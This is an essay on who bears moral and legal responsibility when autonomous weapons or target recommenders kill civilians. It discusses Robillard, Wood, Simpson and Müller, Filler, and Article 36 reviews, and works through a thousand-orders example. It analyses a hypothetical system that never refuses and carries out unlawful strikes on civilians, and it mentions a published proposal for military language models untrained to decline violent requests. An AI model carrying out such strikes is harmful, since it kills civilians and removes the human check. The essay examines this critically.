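In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017), the philosopher Michael Robillard denies that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. He argues that a weapon that is an agent in the morally relevant sense is responsible for its own decisions. Otherwise, responsibility falls on the people behind it, according to what they knew or should have known and whether they could have done otherwise. If none of them could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, like any other unforeseeable equipment failure. In *Does Terminator Have Rights?* (2025), Robillard adds that a weapon that was an agent would also have rights, or at least interests that deserve moral concern.

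Sparrow's child soldier is a problem for this argument, because the child seems to be partly an agent. If agency comes in degrees, there may be machines with enough of it to weaken their commanders' control but too little to be blamed themselves. Robillard says in one place that an autonomous machine would be responsible in proportion to its autonomy, but this doesn't explain why a machine with a quarter of a person's autonomy should take a quarter of the blame for a massacre.

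We can deal with the standing order without settling this. The system built without limits isn't even partly an agent, so the second half of Robillard's dilemma applies, and we have to ask what each person knew and could have done.

That can still be very hard to find out. A reader of the 2017 essay objected that even if no gap exists in principle, there may be one in practice, because so many people contribute and each has only a thin connection to the result. Suppose thirty people worked on the system and each can show that his part met its specification. Robillard accepts that assigning responsibility will then be complicated and imprecise, and suggests borrowing from the law of civil wrongs, which already has rules for long chains of suppliers. Under one of these, strict liability, a drug company can owe compensation even if nobody proves it was careless. A similar rule would get the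 relatives some money, but it wouldn't establish who was at fault.

### Limits that the users set

Another reply, from Wood (2026) in *Ethics and Information Technology*, is that people can control an autonomous weapon even if nobody can intervene after launch, because they choose its fuel, munitions, area, timing and kind of target beforehand. Wood argues that if they understand the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, it extends their will, as a thermostat does when it keeps an office at the temperature somebody chose.

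Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that can't tell a tank from a bulldozer. A careful user keeps it away from building sites, or sends it out at night when the bulldozers are parked. If the weapon hits a bulldozer anyway, the user was still in control of it, and he took a risk that may or may not have been reasonable. A user can control a weapon even when he uses it badly. A man who fires a rifle blindly into the air doesn't know where the bullets will land, but he controls the rifle, and he is using it criminally.

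On this account, users can impose limits on a system that has none of its own. Headquarters could have restricted the system built without limits to the empty road between seven and eight in the morning. It would then have killed only the officer, even though it still had no rule about civilians. The Monday order set no area or hours, which makes it much more like firing into the air.

Wood's argument holds only if the users are competent and act in good faith, and the weapon doesn't keep learning in the field. An operator who was never told in training that the system ignores civilians might sincerely believe that it checks for them. If it then bombs a house with civilians inside, it isn't extending her will, and whoever trained her or wrote the manual is to blame instead.

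Wood is more worried about target recommenders than about autonomous weapons, although recommenders leave the last decision to a person. The user of an autonomous weapon has to think about the attack in advance. A recommender gives its answer before the person has thought about the attack, and he may simply defer to it. Wood calls this offloading one's will. If the system built without limits only recommended the house and a tired major approved it, his signature would make the case look better on paper than the standing order. The major would deserve blame for signing without asking questions, but his superiors would share it if they had given him a hundred houses to approve in one morning.

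### When leaving a limit out is a wrong

Building a torpedo without a rule about hospitals wrongs nobody. Anyone who claims that leaving out a limit was wrong has to show that somebody had a duty to include it, or to make sure that something else served the same purpose.

Simpson and Müller divide the duties between several parties, using the example of a bridge. A public authority sets the standard the bridge must meet, which they call its tolerance level. The engineer builds to that standard, and drivers keep to the posted weight limit. If a seven-tonne lorry brings down a bridge marked for five tonnes, the driver is responsible. If the bridge falls because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible. If it met a standard that was too low, and the engineer had no reason to know this, the public authority is responsible. For weapons, governments would set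 how reliably a weapon must spare civilians, engineers would have to meet that standard, and commanders would have to use the weapon only in the conditions it was approved for.

States already have part of this duty. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that is developing or acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A reviewer who asked how the system built without limits treats bystanders would have found out in an afternoon, and could have approved it for use at sea instead of rejecting it.

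The designer's obligations depend a good deal on what he knew. Sparrow thinks a manufacturer who discloses a weapon's limitations to the buyer passes responsibility to whoever sends it into battle anyway. That is fair if the designer built the system to hunt warships and the army later used it in a town. It is too generous to him if he knew from the start that the army meant to use it in towns and had nothing else in place to protect civilians. The people at risk will never read a warning in the manual, and the warning doesn't oblige the buyer to do anything.

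Leaving out a limit can also be an open decision. For example, the proposal to build military language models without training them to decline violent requests appeared in a published paper, with reasons and test results. If an army adopts it, nobody will be able to say that the subject never came up. The researchers deserve credit for this openness, because it makes the decision easier to criticise than a quiet omission would have been.

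A human check can replace the missing limit. The designer may reasonably leave the moral judgement to a lawyer who reviews every strike with the surveillance report in front of her and has the authority to stop it. But she needs enough time to judge each strike. At 80 targets an hour, the top rate reported for one American system, an officer has 45 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to find out who is asleep in a house.

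Sometimes two organisations each rely on the other to provide a check. For example, a company leaves out any rule about civilians because the army has lawyers. Two years later, the army cuts the number of lawyers because the new system has passed its review and the army assumes it contains safeguards. Nobody decided to go without a check, and each side can give a sensible reason for what it did. The official responsible for overseeing the whole arrangement is probably most at fault. If nobody had that job, the people who set up the programme are at fault for not creating it.

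In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler makes the stronger claim that any accountability gap from military AI results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. Robillard and Sparrow both accept that genuine accidents are possible, and if they are, Filler's claim is too broad. But it seems right for omissions like the one in the house case. Filler also warns against treating logs as a solution. A log can help an investigator reconstruct how a system reached its output, but somebody still has to answer for that output. Arkin and colleagues tried to assign that responsibility in advance with a prototype "responsibility advisor", which deals with the operator's authorisation before the mission begins.

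### A thousand orders

Suppose an army unit receives 1,000 orders to strike in a year, and 20 of them are unlawful. Some would kill far too many civilians. Others target combatants but are unlawful because those combatants have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, or because the attack would be needlessly destructive. The unit's soldiers refuse 6 of the unlawful orders and carry out 14. The army then replaces the soldiers with a system that never refuses, and adds no other check. If the orders stay the same, the system carries out all 20 unlawful strikes, 6 more than the soldiers did.

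The officers who gave the orders are responsible for those six, but they can't be the only ones. They gave the same 20 orders when the soldiers were there, so the increase came from replacing the soldiers, and the people who decided to do that are responsible for it. They include the general who approved the replacement, the office that bought a system that never refuses, and the company, if it knew that nothing else would catch such orders.

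These people didn't choose any of the six targets, and nobody will ever know which six they are, because an investigator would find 20 bombed sites and no sign of which orders a soldier would have refused. The victims' relatives can learn who ordered a strike, but not whether a soldier would have stopped it. If soldiers had been equally likely to refuse any of the 20 orders, each group of victims lost a 30 per cent chance of being spared. Soldiers probably refuse the most flagrant orders most often, so the families in the house lost a greater chance than that.

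The replacement also leaves fewer people to prosecute. If all 20 orders were manifestly unlawful, each of the 14 strikes under the old arrangement involved an officer who gave the order and a soldier who should have disobeyed it. Under the new arrangement, all 20 strikes are carried out, and there is no soldier to charge for any of them.

The general should have asked somebody to look at the six orders that soldiers refused, even if he says he had no idea refusals mattered. Six refusals in 1,000 orders is 0.6 per cent, and a report on efficiency could easily list them as failures to be eliminated. But anyone who looked at the orders themselves would have seen that soldiers were blocking nearly a third of the unlawful strikes.

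He might have a better defence if the system did well in other ways. Suppose that in 10 of the 980 lawful orders the soldiers killed people they shouldn't have, because they were angry or hadn't checked the target, and that the system does this in only 2. A basic legal check would cost little and would stop 12 of the 20 unlawful orders.

| Arrangement | Unlawful orders carried out | Lawful orders that go wrong | Total bad strikes |
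|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| System with no check | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| System with a legal check | 8 | 2 | 10 |

Simpson and Müller set two conditions for using such weapons. The risk to civilians must be lower than it would be with an all-human army, and it must be as low as is technologically feasible. If all the bad strikes are about equally deadly for civilians, the system without a check failed the first condition in the original example but narrowly passes it here. It still fails the second. The general can truthfully say he reduced the total from 24 to 22, but he could have reduced it to 10, and he owes an explanation for the other 12. He might have one if the check would also have blocked so many lawful orders that the army couldn't defend a town.

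Simpson and Müller accept a smaller responsibility gap. If an army has met both conditions and its weapon still occasionally kills a civilian through a malfunction, they think nobody is to blame, just as nobody is to blame when a flood that comes once in 300 years destroys a well-built bridge. The army might still owe compensation. This gap doesn't include the six strikes, because the system didn't malfunction and carried out its orders exactly as its buyers had asked.

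### Command responsibility and state responsibility

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so for now lawyers have to work with rules that states wrote for people. In November 2026, a United Nations conference in Geneva failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate such a treaty, a failure that JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to American and Russian opposition. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028. Wood quotes a draft text from the UN's expert group under which these weapons would have to be "operated under a responsible chain of command".

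Command responsibility is the rule that a military superior can be guilty of crimes that his subordinates commit. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, prosecutors must show that he had effective control over them, that he knew or should have known about the crimes, and that he failed to take reasonable measures to prevent them or have them punished. The rule is useful against a general who hears that his operators are sending the system into towns and does nothing. It is hard to apply to the system's own actions, because it holds a superior responsible for someone else's crime and a machine can't commit a crime. A prosecutor would have to treat the system as a weapon and charge the people who used it.

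The case is strong if headquarters knew about the forty people, but weaker if it only gave the standing order. The Rome Statute makes a disproportionate attack a crime only if the attacker knew that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive, and the officers who gave the Monday order can say they knew nothing about the house. A court might not believe them, particularly if they had avoided finding out. But they could be acquitted, and this would be a gap in criminal law. The gap has little to do with autonomy, since an officer who aimed a howitzer at the house without asking who was inside could try the same defence. The defence also gets harder to use after each such strike, because everyone who reads the report of the first one knows what the system does to bystanders.

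Armed forces can hold officers to a stricter standard than criminal courts do. Filler gives the example of a US Navy captain whose crew negligently causes a collision while she is asleep. She loses her command because her job included building a crew that could sail safely without her. On the same grounds, an army could remove the general who approved the system, without having to prove that he knew about any particular house.

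A state is responsible for what its armed forces do and owes reparation when they break the law of war, whether or not any individual is found guilty. Leveringhaus mentions Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant who left his base in Afghanistan without permission, went on a shooting rampage and was later charged with seventeen murders. The United States paid compensation to those affected, even though he had acted alone. It would be strange if a state owed less for a system it had bought, tested and sent out itself. In practice, families often have no court where they can make a foreign state pay, and a state may pay without admitting fault or naming anyone responsible.

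The state might argue that the attack wasn't disproportionate because nobody expected forty deaths. But attackers must also take all feasible precautions. If somebody could have counted the people in the house and nobody did, the state broke that rule, and the fact that it didn't know how many people were inside is part of the evidence of the breach.

"The system had no such rule" fails as a defence for much the same reason. The people who use a weapon have to obey the law whatever is in its software, just as a driver who runs over a pedestrian is not excused because his car had no rule against it. If the commander knew that the system ignored civilians, he had a reason to check for them himself. The buyer and the designer come close to admitting fault when they say it, since they could have put a rule in or insisted on a check elsewhere. The defence helps only someone who had good reason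 to think the rule was there, such as an operator whose manual said that the system checked for civilians. She would have to produce the manual, and whoever wrote it would then face questions.
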